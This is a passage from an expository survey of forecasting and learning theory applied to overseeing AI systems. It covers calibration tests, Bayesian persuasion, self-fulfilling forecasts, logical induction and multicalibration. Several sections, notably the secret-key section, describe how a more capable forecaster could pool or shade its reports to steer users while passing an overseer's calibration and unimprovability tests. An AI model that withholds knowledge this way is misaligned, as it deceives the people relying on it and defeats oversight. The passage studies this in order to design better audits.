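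Calibration rules out reports that are more extreme than the truth, but it allows vaguer ones. Jain and Perchet illustrate this with weather that stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8. Over ten days, a forecaster that truthfully reports 80% and 20% passes their test, as does one that blurs its reports to 60% and 40%, but one that reports 100% and 0% fails.

By the main theorem, the most the forecaster can gain equals the value of a *Bayesian persuasion* problem, a model that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. In that model, a sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will say in each situation, and the listener knows the rule. This commitment is usually the least realistic part of the model, since a sender would often like to break its rule once it has learned the facts. In Jain and Perchet's model, the calibration test replaces the commitment.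 If the forecaster reported 0.5 on more of the 0.2 days than its rule allows, its record for 0.5 reports would drift away from 50% and it would fail the test.

With two kinds of day, a graph of the forecaster's payoff against its report shows the largest share of days on which a calibrated strategy can make the user act. The payoff is 0 for reports below 0.5 and 1 for reports of 0.5 or above. A straight line connects the payoff of 0 at a report of 0.2 to the payoff of 1 at a report of 0.5. The largest share is the height of this line at 0.4, the average of the true probabilities, which is (0.4 − 0.2)/(0.5 − 0.2) = 2/3.

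A forecaster can't do better by occasionally failing the test if the penalty for failing is large enough. It could use the days on which it fails to get rid of inconvenient outcomes, but Jain and Perchet prove that the gain from doing so is at most proportional to the number of failures.

Pooling can require individual reports that are far from the true probability. In Jain and Perchet's application, a financial platform forecasts whether the market will be in a good state, and the true probability is always either 5% or 95%. Users spend more time on the platform when its forecasts leave them uncertain, but the platform also gains reputation from precise forecasts. For suitable weights on these two goals, its best strategy is to report only 15% and 85%. It reports 85% on eight ninths of the 95% days and 15% on the remaining ninth, when it tells users that an almost certain good market is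 unlikely. It treats the 5% days symmetrically, so its calibration is perfect. If it reported 85% on every 95% day and 15% on every 5% day, the good state would follow the 85% report too often. The strategy's Brier score is 0.1275, against 0.0475 for honest reports.

### What knowledge is worth to the forecaster

Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster that knows nothing about the process can also pass a calibration test, but Jain and Perchet show that it has less to gain from doing so than an informed one. If an adversary may choose the outcomes, the ignorant forecaster can approximately guarantee itself only the worst payoff that any calibrated pooling could give it at the observed frequency of the event. If the outcomes follow a fixed but unknown Markov chain, in which the next outcome depends only on the last few, it can guarantee itself roughly the payoff from always reporting the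 long-run frequency.

If an event happens on 40% of days and the user acts at a forecast of 0.5, both guarantees are zero, but a forecaster that knows which kind of day it is gets the user to act on two thirds of days. On this account, a forecaster doesn't need knowledge to be believed, but it gains much more from being believed if it has that knowledge. This is a problem for an overseer who hopes that a more capable system will be more useful, because the system may use its extra knowledge to choose which days to pool.

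### Users who judge by their own results

The user in the example believes any forecaster that passes the test. Jain and Perchet justify this seemingly naive trust with the idea of *regret*. A user has no regret about a given report if no single action, taken on every day he received that report, would have given him a better average result than what he did. They prove that a user who takes the best action according to calibrated forecasts has no regret in the long run.

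This is a weak defence, because regret compares the user's results only with what he could have achieved from the same reports. In the two-kinds-of-day example, he acts whenever the report is 0.5 and gains nothing on average. He would also have gained nothing if he had never acted on those days, so he has no regret, even though honest forecasts would have earned him 0.10 a day.

A user could stop taking the stated numbers at face value and, after each report, choose whichever action has worked best after that report in the past. Many standard learning algorithms work roughly like this. Jain and Perchet prove that an informed forecaster can do at least as well against such a user as against the calibration test, and sometimes strictly better.

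In their example, the event has a 20% chance on half the days and an 80% chance on the other half, and the user chooses among four actions. No calibrated strategy earns the forecaster more than 2 a day. The forecaster can average 28/11, or about 2.55, by using two labels, "low" and "high", correctly for the first half of the game and then swapping them. For a while after the swap, the user's accumulated record still favours his old response to "low". Then he moves to a neighbouring action that happens to suit the forecaster, and he stays there until the end. The payoffs also imply that the user averages 5 a day, against 6.4 with honest labels. He could have earned the same 5 without any forecasts by always taking one of the middle actions.

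Calibration would have protected him. If "low" had been stated as 20%, he would have noticed that the event followed it more and more often, and by the end half the time.

### Charging for miscalibration

*Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) replaces the pass-or-fail test with a penalty that grows with the gap between what a forecaster claims and what is true. Its motivating example is an online platform that recommends products, and the penalty represents damage to the platform's reputation. The customer is more sophisticated than Jain and Perchet's decision-maker. He doesn't see the platform's algorithm, but he understands the platform's incentives and interprets its claims accordingly.

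In one of their examples, a quarter of the products are good and worth 1 to the customer, and the rest are bad and cost him 1. The platform knows which are good and wants to sell as many as possible. If it faces no penalty for miscalibration, it will attach its most persuasive claim to every product. The customer knows this, so he never buys.

Now let the cost be λ times the average gap between claimed and true probabilities. In the platform's best equilibrium, it describes half of all products as having a 50% chance of being good. These are all the good ones and a third of the bad ones, so the claim is true. At λ = 1 the customer buys only half of the products with this description, because if he bought more, the platform would gain by giving the description to more bad products. At λ = 2 the cost alone is high enough to prevent this, and he buys every product with the description.

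Raising the cost from 0 to 2 therefore increases the platform's sales from nothing to half of all products. The customer's average gain stays at zero, because a product with a 50% chance of being good has no expected value to him. Guo and Shmaya prove a more general result for settings where a customer can only buy or not buy and the platform only wants him to buy. In the platform's best equilibrium, it is calibrated, the customer is indifferent, and the platform's payoff never falls as the cost of miscalibration rises. Other equilibria exist, including one in which the platform reveals nothing, so the platform can achieve this outcome but is not guaranteed it.

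In earlier models where lying is penalized, a sender discloses everything if the penalty is large enough. The sender in those models can only name a state, such as "this product is good", so it must name the true state to avoid lying. But a forecaster that reports probabilities can say "50%" about a product it knows is bad, and it faces no penalty for miscalibration as long as half the products it labels "50%" are good.

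Not every penalty produces perfect calibration. Some measures of the gap barely penalize small discrepancies, and Guo and Shmaya show that the platform exaggerates under one of these, the Kullback–Leibler distance. With their formula and λ = 2, it claims about 70% for products of which 50% are good, and the customer buys anyway because he expects the exaggeration. They compare this with the property website Redfin, which labelled a home "hot" if it estimated at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Guo and Shmaya tracked 2,150 such homes in Cook County, Illinois, in March 2018, and only 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time. The data fit their model, but would fit equally well if the algorithm were overconfident by mistake. In either case, an outsider can find and correct the error with a spreadsheet, which is impossible with calibrated pooling.

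### What a proper scoring rule changes

Jain and Perchet leave open which tests would make honest reporting the forecaster's best choice. An obvious candidate is to reward the forecaster by a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, which penalizes vagueness as well as miscalibration.

In the two-kinds-of-day example, the forecaster can get the user to act on an extra day by reporting 0.5 when the chance is 0.2, which worsens its expected score by 0.3² = 0.09. To stay calibrated, it must also report 0.5 on three 0.6 days, which worsens the score by another 0.01 each. The total loss is 0.12, a third more than it would be without the calibration test. The forecaster will still shade its reports if an extra day of action matters more to it than that loss.

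Jain and Perchet's financial platform faces the same trade-off. Its gain in reputation from a report f is proportional to (f − 0.5)², and the expected Brier score of a calibrated report is 0.25 − (f − 0.5)², so the platform is in effect rewarded for a lower Brier score. It still blurs its forecasts when user engagement matters enough, but they become more precise as the weight on reputation grows.

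An overseer can therefore discourage shading by making the score matter more, and this works even if she never notices any. If training rewards only the score, the forecaster has nothing to gain by pooling days. But she can't easily confirm that the incentive has worked. She sees a calibrated forecaster with a score of 0.22, which is the same record an honest forecaster would have if its information sorted the days only into a 0.5 group and a 0.2 group. To find out that the forecaster could have scored 0.02 better, she needs a benchmark that can reach 0.20.

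A good benchmark for one forecaster may be useless for a stronger one. Suppose a second forecaster foresees every outcome, and the event still happens on 40% of days. It can report 0.5 on all of those days and on an equal number of days when the event won't happen, and 0 on the remaining 20%.

| Forecaster | Days on which the user acts | Brier score | User's gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the kind of day, honest | 50% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
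| Knows the kind of day, shades | 67% | 0.22 | 0 |
| Knows every outcome, honest | 40% | 0 | 0.40 |
| Knows every outcome, shades | 80% | 0.20 | 0 |

The all-knowing forecaster that shades its reports gets the same score as the honest, weaker one. An overseer who used the weaker forecaster as her benchmark would conclude that the two are equally good, even though the stronger one withholds information worth 0.40 a day to the user. If the stronger forecaster picked its false alarms at random, she could find a correction by combining both sets of reports, but not by comparing their scores.

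### Forecasts that change the outcome

So far the forecasts have influenced what the user does, but not whether the event happens. Published forecasts sometimes do both. Suppose a newspaper prints a daily probability of a run on a certain bank. If it prints 0.5 or more, depositors panic and a run becomes 90% likely. If it prints anything lower, most stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%.

A forecaster that prints 0.9 and one that prints 0.1 are both calibrated, and each has an expected Brier score of 0.09. Both are also honest, because each report matches what the forecaster believes once the report is public. No observer can improve either forecast, however much computing power she has. After the paper has printed 0.9, the chance of a run is 0.9, so any private correction would make the estimate worse. Pooling in the earlier example left an error that a well-informed observer could find,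 but here there is none, even though the first forecaster causes nine times as many bank runs as the second.

The two forecasters differ in what would have happened after a different report. A record of reports and outcomes contains no information about this if the forecaster always reports the same number.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a report a *fixed point* if it equals what the forecaster believes once it has made that report. In the newspaper example, 0.1 and 0.9 are the fixed points. A forecaster that only wants a good score usually won't report a fixed point. For every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only honest reports maximize the expected score when reports don't affect the outcome), there are situations with a single fixed point in which some other report has a better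 expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how reports influence outcomes, the report with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point.

The Brier score shows why. Let f(p) be the chance of the event after a report of p. With f(p) in place of a fixed belief, the expected score becomes

f(p)·(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))·p² = p² + f(p)·(1 − 2p).

At a fixed point, the slope of this expression is f′(p)·(1 − 2p), where f′ measures how strongly the report influences the outcome. The slope is zero only if the report has no influence there or the fixed point is 0.5. Otherwise the forecaster can improve its score by moving its report slightly towards the nearer extreme. The small error in the report barely worsens the score, and the move makes the event easier to predict.

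Suppose the only fixed point is 0.7 and raising the report by 0.10 raises the chance of the event by 0.02. The report with the best expected Brier score is then about 0.767, which makes the true chance 0.713. The expected score improves only from 0.21 to 0.207 (lower is better), but the report is about 0.05 above the true chance. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen effects of reports on those outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found an average error of 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and true distributions. These are toy models, and they don't establish how strongly real forecasts influence events.

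The paper also has a bank-run example, in which the chance of a run rises smoothly with the report and the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Working out the Brier score for that curve, where lower is better, shows that the best report is 1, which is not a fixed point. Announcing a run with certainty makes it 94.6% likely and gives an expected score of 0.054, compared with 0.09 at either 0.1 or 0.9. A forecaster that cared only about its own accuracy would therefore choose the report that makes a run most likely.

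An overseer could detect part of this, because runs would follow reports of 100% only 94.6% of the time, and she could correct the forecasts accordingly. In the simpler example with a fixed point of 0.7, she would need roughly 290 forecasts before the error reached two standard errors. The choice between a report near 0.1 and one near 0.9 causes far more harm, and her corrections wouldn't change that choice.

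### Remedies for self-fulfilling forecasts

One possible remedy is a better scoring rule. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep the best report as close to a fixed point as the designer likes, provided there is a known limit on how strongly reports influence outcomes. But the stakes must vary exponentially across the range of probabilities. A human expert might lose millions for a mistake near 2/3 and a few cents for the same mistake near 1/2, and an AI system trained this way might forecast badly wherever the stakes are low. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can achieve the same precision. Even with two, the forecaster still prefers some fixed points to others and will choose either the highest or the lowest.

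The paper also considers training methods that don't reward the forecaster for its influence. At each step, these methods treat the outcomes that followed the previous report as given and adjust the next report to match them. Under suitable conditions, the reports settle at a fixed point that depends on where they start, and the forecaster doesn't select that point for any purpose. On the paper's bank-run curve, a forecaster that starts at 0.55 drifts down to 0.1, and one that starts at 0.65 drifts up to 0.9. These methods remove the incentive to cause a run, but the forecaster could still cause one by accident.

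Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) discuss the problem in *Conditioning Predictive Models* for large language models that people use to predict the future. Such a model learns from historical text that its own predictions never influenced, so training favors neither taking account of its effect on the world nor ignoring it. They think a capable model might do either once people ask it about the future and act on its answers.

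If the forecaster does take account of its influence, they expect it to tend to favour predictable worlds, and they point out that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. People might refuse to act on forecasts of obviously terrible outcomes, but this would favour futures that merely look good to the people reading the forecast. Refusal may also be unrealistic. In their stock-market example, a model's prediction that prices will fall sets off widespread selling. Everyone would prefer prices to rise, but each investor who believes the forecast is still better off selling.

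Hubinger and colleagues first propose asking the model about a world in which nobody sees its predictions. The newspaper's forecaster would then estimate the chance of a run if the paper printed nothing, and its estimate could not affect that chance. They consider this significant progress but have two reservations. A model with goals beyond its current prediction might still try to influence the world. The model might also assign such a low probability to people ignoring a powerful predictor that it bases its answer on a strange world that would explain their doing so, such as one controlled by a deceptive AI.

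This remedy also limits which forecasts an overseer can score. If she publishes a forecast, the outcome is no longer evidence of what would have happened if she hadn't. She can score only the forecasts she keeps secret, and nobody benefits from those.

She could instead reward the forecaster for choosing fixed points with good outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues reply that this amounts to building an agent that pursues those outcomes, which defeats the purpose of using a predictor. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest the more cautious course of using a model that reports fixed points only when there is a single fixed point and it is desirable. To recognize such a case, the overseer would have to know how people will respond to every report the system might make, which in their model only the forecaster knows.

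## Formal reasoners that no efficient observer can exploit

The forecasters in the last section could hide information because the user could not work out something they knew. Agent foundations, a branch of AI theory that studies idealised reasoners, draws a more favourable conclusion from the same kind of inability. Every real reasoner has limited computing power, so perhaps the most anyone can ask of it is that no observer with limited computing power can predict its errors.

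Standard probability theory requires a reasoner to recognize every logical consequence of its beliefs. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, because a consequence is at least as probable as whatever implies it. Yet anyone who has not computed the digit would sensibly give φ a probability of 10%.

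Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, gives an everyday example. A car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers ten to one that the number is not prime. About 6% of numbers of this size are prime. A quick check shows that this one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the probability to about 22%, so the bet is worth taking. The bet loses because the number is 271 × 28,099. Someone with a calculator would have said 0%, but 22% is a reasonable answer for someone with a few seconds to think.

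### A market in mathematical claims

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each day the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every claim in a formal language, and it must buy or sell shares at that price. A share pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow *deductive process*, such as a community of mathematicians checking proofs, publishes a growing list of theorems.

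A *trader* is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, given the prices so far. It is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its holdings have one possible value for each assignment of true and false to the claims that is consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader *exploits* the reasoner's prices if, across all days and assignments, its possible losses stay within some fixed limit but its possible gains grow without limit. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

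Suppose the reasoner prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day, so its total profit grows without limit.

Every trader is a test of the kind used in the residual condition. A trader that buys h shares at price p gains h·(y − p), where y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 otherwise. The residual condition keeps the average of these gains below ε, while logical induction rules out unlimited total gains. Logical induction is therefore stricter about small errors that persist, since even a tenth of a cent a day adds up to an unlimited sum, but it sets no cap on what a trader may gain before the reasoner learns.

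### How to set the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. With a single trader, the reasoner can read the trader's strategy before it posts any prices. Prices can be adjusted by raising the price of each claim the trader would buy and lowering the price of each claim it would sell, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit, whichever claims turn out to be true. The algorithm searches for a close approximation to these prices, at which the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n and therefore at most $1 in total.

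The theorem applies only if the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices. The claim "this claim's price is below 50 cents" shows why this matters. A trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or more would profit at every possible price. A trader that switches continuously from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between, and the reasoner can set that price.

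The algorithm lists all efficient traders and merges them into one. It runs each trader separately with budgets of $1, $2 and so on, and scales down any trade that could exceed the budget. The k-th trader with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 1/2^(k+b), so the merged trader can never lose more than $2. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the merged trader could too. The reasoner posts prices that the merged trader cannot exploit, so no efficient trader can exploit them.

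### What follows from the criterion

To prove that a logical inductor has some property, Garrabrant and colleagues usually describe a trader that would grow rich if the property failed. For instance, if the price of a claim kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60. Since no such trader can exploit a logical inductor, the price of every claim must converge.

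The limiting prices are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. Theorems end up at $1, disprovable claims end up at $0, and the prices of two mutually exclusive claims add up to the price of the claim that one of them is true.

A reasoner that waited for proofs could also price theorems correctly in the limit, but a logical inductor learns patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, nobody can prove this in general, and each run takes far longer than the one before. The only way to prove that run n outputs one of these numbers may be to finish the run. After seeing enough cases, a logical inductor prices the claim about run n close to $1 by day n, however long the run takes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of them.

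Some sequences have no pattern that an efficient program can find. If no efficient program can predict certain remote digits of π, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to "this digit is a 7" until it can compute the digit.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a result stronger than calibration. For any selection of claims that an efficient program can make from the prices, the average error converges to zero if it converges at all.

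The average error may never settle, even for a reasoner that assigns the right probabilities. Suppose claims come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the claims in a group are true if a remote digit of π chosen for that group is even, and false otherwise. The right price for each claim is 50 cents. But if the group of 1,000 comes out true, at least 90% of the claims so far are true, and the reasoner looks badly calibrated. If the next group comes out false, it looks badly calibrated in the other direction. An evaluator faces the same problem when hundreds of her questions depend on the outcome of one election. The average error is sure to shrink to zero only if an efficient program could find each answer in the selection before the reasoner has to price the next claim.

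### The most accurate efficient estimate

Kosoy's definition is closer to the one for forecasters because it uses squared error. The questions come from a fixed distribution and have definite answers, such as whether a random k-digit number is prime. An estimator is *optimal* if it runs in polynomial time and no other polynomial-time program has a noticeably lower mean squared error. The permitted difference must shrink towards zero as k grows, and in the strictest version it must shrink faster than any inverse power of k.

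The theory has its own residual condition, called orthogonality, which requires the mean of (P − y)·S to be close to zero for every efficient program S, where P is the estimate and y is the true answer. Kosoy proves that optimality and orthogonality imply each other for estimators that may use a short string of outside advice, much as unimprovability and the residual condition do for forecasters.

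Optimal estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. They are calibrated under mild conditions, they add up for mutually exclusive events, and dividing one by another gives a conditional probability. An optimal estimator is also simple to build if sample questions can be generated along with their answers. The estimator runs every program up to a certain length on the samples, stops each one after a time limit, and answers the real question with the program that had the lowest squared error.

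### Testing a rival's advice

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the idea from beliefs to decisions. Its agent faces a series of choices, and each time it picks an option and estimates the reward. The agent is compared with *hypotheses*, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward.

The agent must meet two requirements. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it by sometimes doing what it recommends. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

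Suppose that in each round an agent chooses between a known sum x, between 0 and 1, and a bet that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of π is 1. An agent that always takes the bet and alternates between estimates of 0 and 1 meets the requirement on averages, but it ignores x. One hypothesis recommends the sum and promises x. This promise is always met, so the agent must eventually estimate at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 0.5. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the tests confirm that promise, so the agent must also estimate at least 0.5. Because its estimates may not exceed its rewards, it has to earn the larger of x and 0.5, which requires taking the bet when x is below 0.5 and the sum when x is above it.

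These tests could help with forecasts that change the outcome, such as the newspaper's forecast of a bank run, because they show what happens when a different forecast is published. In the theory of bounded inductive rationality, a rival controls some rounds and the agent sees the result. An overseer could similarly publish a second system's forecast on some days, although few people would want to do this with forecasts of bank runs.

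### Estimators that judge their own errors

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) try to formalise the best guess a mathematician makes without a proof. Most of the work took place at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that hopes to use such estimates to understand neural networks. A *heuristic estimator* takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns an estimate that reflects those arguments.

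Before any digits are calculated, a reasonable estimate for the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120 is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Calculating that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5 should move the estimate to 90.5. After all twenty calculations, the estimate reaches the true value, 78.

Christiano and colleagues propose that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If its estimate for √101 is 90 before it sees the calculation, it should also expect to answer 90 afterwards, since otherwise it should already have changed its answer. They also require *error orthogonality*: the estimator should expect its error on one quantity to be uncorrelated with its estimate of any other. Otherwise it could use the second estimate to improve the first.

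Both requirements have a loophole because they rely on the estimator to assess its own errors. The estimator could detect expressions that refer to its own output and return whatever value satisfies the requirement. For the same reason, an overseer should be wary of an AI system's own assessment that its errors are unpredictable.

Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider an external standard, which requires the estimator's actual errors over a known distribution of problems to be uncorrelated with a few chosen predictors. This is the residual condition for a very small auditor class, yet it can be extremely hard to meet exactly. They prove that when the task is to estimate the expected product of several correlated normal variables, computing a linear estimator that meets the condition is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle. They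 could compute approximate versions efficiently under some assumptions. A predictable error may mean only that the correction required too much computation, so an evaluator has to allow some tolerance even for a small set of tests.

### Bits from a secret key

Cryptographers build generators that stretch a short secret key into a long stream of bits. Anyone with the key can compute the stream quickly, but no efficient program without the key can distinguish the stream from coin tosses, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Kosoy proves that, under this assumption, a constant estimate of 0.5 is optimal for some problems in which every question has a definite answer.

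Suppose a forecaster has to predict one bit of such a stream each day. Without the key, it can do no better than report 0.5 every day, which scores 0.25. An efficient observer without the key cannot improve these reports. If she had a test h for which the mean of h·(y − 0.5) was noticeably different from zero, she could use it to guess the bits better than chance, which would break the generator. A forecaster with the key could report every bit correctly and score 0.

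Now suppose a system has the key and still reports 0.5. Its report differs from its belief by 0.5 every day, the largest gap possible with a report of 0.5. Its belief contains no error, so everything the observer attributes to chance is shading. It produces the same record as the forecaster that knows nothing, so it passes every efficient test while withholding everything it knows.

The system can also withhold selectively. If it reports the correct bit on a fraction r of days and 0.5 on the rest, it scores 0.25·(1 − r). It stays unimprovable as long as the bits it withholds still look like coin tosses. An unimprovable forecaster can therefore have any score from 0 to 0.25. It could answer routine questions honestly and report 0.5 whenever it has an interest in the decision.

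Collecting more data does not help the observer, even though the data eventually determine the key. Each day's outcome rules out about half of the remaining keys, so if the key has 256 bits, almost certainly only one is left after 300 days. With unlimited computing power she could find it by trying every key.

Few real events resemble an encrypted stream this closely. But a system may have used documents that its overseer has never seen, and her tests then fail simply because she lacks the information. In either case, she needs a way to extract what the system has learned, or training that gives the system no incentive to withhold it.

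### What an evaluator can check

An evaluator cannot use these definitions to certify an AI forecaster from its past prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days, even if it prices every claim at zero on day 23. Whether a reasoner is a logical inductor therefore depends entirely on its future prices, and ten years of past prices, excellent or absurd, cannot settle it. The other guarantees are also about limits. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, a rational agent must converge to even bets on unpredictable binary digits of π, but it need not start with them.

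The evaluator cannot calculate how long to wait, either. Suppose she had a formula that gave, for any theorem and any margin, a day after which the theorem's price would stay within that margin of $1. She could then settle whether any claim is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a day on which the price was too low for a theorem. One search would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable claim never converges to $1. No program can decide provability in general, so no program can compute such a formula. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, notes that the theory also gives no usable estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a task, and no upper bound on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do.

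The class of efficient traders also differs from any real group of auditors because it includes traders that an auditor has no way to find and so cannot use. For any fixed key, some efficient trader has the key written into its program and would exploit a market that priced every bit at 50 cents. A logical inductor that received the bits day by day would therefore have to learn to predict them eventually, though this might take an astronomical amount of computation. Kosoy's result avoids this problem because the keys get longer as the questions get harder, and no single program can contain them all.

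Reasoners of this kind also have to be stronger than the observers they resist. The logical induction algorithm runs more and more traders each day and searches for suitable prices by brute force, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it impractical. Kosoy's estimator tests all programs of up to l bits on l⁴ sample questions. For l = 20, it needs more than 300 billion runs (about two million programs on 160,000 questions) to match every program that fits in less than three characters of text. The theory fits the position of someone overseeing a superhuman system, since she is the weaker party, but when the system passes her tests, she may learn only that it could anticipate them.

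None of the definitions mentions concealed knowledge. In logical induction, the posted price is the belief, so the two cannot differ. But a trained AI system that posted the same prices would also satisfy the criterion, whatever else it had computed.

### Whether a better standard exists

Defenders of these definitions can reply that nothing stronger is achievable. Under the classical argument for the laws of probability, a rational person should never accept bets that guarantee a bookmaker a profit. But a bookmaker who knows one mathematical fact that the person has not worked out can guarantee a profit, so only someone who knew all of mathematics could meet this standard. An algorithm can meet it if the bookmaker is restricted to efficient strategies.

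Requiring that no efficient trader can exploit a reasoner also helps secure other desirable properties. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that philosophers and mathematicians have wanted from reasoning about mathematics. They designed their algorithm to have two of them: a computer can run it, and no efficient trader can exploit it. Ten others followed. Some of the rest are out of reach, because no computable method can have all 17.

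Oesterheld and colleagues make a similar argument about decisions. They say that no theory can tell an agent how to make the best use of ten hours on a particular computer, or what odds to accept on an unsolved conjecture. They say the more modest goal of learning to do well in the limit remains.

This is a good defence of unimprovability as a standard for a reasoner no stronger than the observers. In that case the standard nearly determines the answer. Suppose two estimators P and Q both satisfy the orthogonality condition with tolerance ε, and the observer can compute both. She can then use their difference, P − Q, as a test. Since

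(P − Q)² = (P − y)·(P − Q) − (Q − y)·(P − Q),

and the mean of each term on the right is at most ε in size, the mean squared difference between P and Q is at most 2ε. Two reasoners that pass must therefore give nearly the same answers, and neither can be hiding much that the other reveals.

The argument fails if the observer cannot compute one of the estimates. A forecaster with the secret key could report 0.5 every day or report every bit correctly. Both are unimprovable, but the mean squared difference between them is 0.25. Unimprovability therefore does not determine what a forecaster stronger than its overseer should report. The defenders may be right that a limited reasoner can do no better than be unimprovable by reasoners like it, but a system with the key can do better than 0.5, and its overseer has good reason to want it to.

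## Which auditor classes would detect error and shading

An overseer who cannot work out what a system knows can still test it further by recording more about each question, splitting her questions into groups, asking the system extra questions, or reading its code. Learning theorists have established what most of these steps add. Much of their work began in research on fairness, where researchers worried that an algorithm might be accurate overall but wrong about particular groups of people.

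### Auditors who see only reports and outcomes

The weakest auditor has only the forecaster's reports and the outcomes that followed. If she ignores the order of the questions, every test she can run is a function h of the report p. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, show that the largest value of E[h(p)·(y − p)] she can reach, where y is the outcome and h lies between −1 and 1, equals the average gap between the reports and the observed frequencies, so she can detect only miscalibration.

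She can also use any miscalibration she finds to make better forecasts. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, show how to do this as the forecasts arrive. Each time the forecaster reports 70%, she looks up the earlier days on which it reported 70% and announces the share of them on which it rained, say 40%. In the long run, her Brier score is better than the forecaster's by at least the calibration part of the forecaster's score. This holds for every sequence of reports and outcomes, so even a forecaster that knows the method can prevent the improvement only by being calibrated.

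The method can be slow. After t days on which the forecaster has used n different numbers, the observer's score exceeds the refinement part of the forecaster's score by at most n·(ln t + 1)/t. For a forecaster that reports in steps of ten percentage points, n is 11 and the limit is 0.087 after 1,000 days and 0.011 after 10,000. These limits are worst cases, but many real biases add less than 0.01 to the forecaster's score, which is smaller than either limit. If nearly every report is a new number, the observer has almost no earlier days with the same report to learn from.

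The method uses only how the forecaster sorts the days, so it would work just as well if the reports were "red day" and "blue day". A system that reports 0.6 whenever it believes 0.7, and gives a different report for each of its other beliefs, therefore hides information only briefly. Information stays hidden only when the system gives the same report on days about which it has different beliefs, as in the two-kinds-of-day example. Foster and Hart point out that no method can guarantee a score below the refinement part.

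A second forecaster may give different reports on days when the first gives the same one. As in cross-calibration, the observer sorts days by the pair of reports and announces the past frequency for each pair. In the long run she scores at least as well as either forecaster, and even a poor second forecaster helps if its reports contain information missing from the first one's. But if each forecaster has 11 possible reports, there are 121 pairs, so the limit above becomes eleven times as large.

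### Auditors who can pick out groups

Pooling can also result from neglect. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a lender's algorithm that focuses on customers who bring in more money and assigns every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability is the community's average, the algorithm is perfectly calibrated for the community, but the lender refuses all its members, including those who would have repaid.

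An auditor can catch this if she can pick out the creditworthy members from their files. Suppose she has a list of groups, which may overlap. A forecaster is *multi-accurate* if, in each group, the average report is within a small margin α of the share of cases in which the event happened. It is *multicalibrated* if it is also calibrated within each group. Multi-accuracy allows a forecaster to report 0.9 and 0.1 for two equal halves of a group when the true rates are 0.7 and 0.3, because the errors cancel, but multicalibration rules this out.

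The auditor must be able to identify the groups before the outcomes arrive. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine forecasts made a year ahead for ten winter days in two cities. The forecaster gives a 0.8 chance of rain each day in city A and 0.2 in city B, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A correctly complains that her sunny days were just as sunny as B's but had a much higher forecast chance of rain. However, nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. An auditor who forms groups after seeing the outcomes will find errors in any forecaster that is ever uncertain.

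Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that repairs a forecaster:

1. Search for a group and a report value for which the event's frequency differs from the report by more than the margin.
2. Move those reports to the observed frequency.
3. Repeat until the search finds nothing.

Moving the reports to close a gap of g on a share w of cases lowers the Brier score by w·g². The score cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually end. If each correction closes a gap of 0.1 on 1% of cases, a forecaster that starts at 0.2 can receive at most 2,000 of them. Because each correction lowers the score, the process does not make a good forecaster worse. Developers can train a neural network for accuracy alone and apply the corrections afterwards with almost no loss of accuracy.

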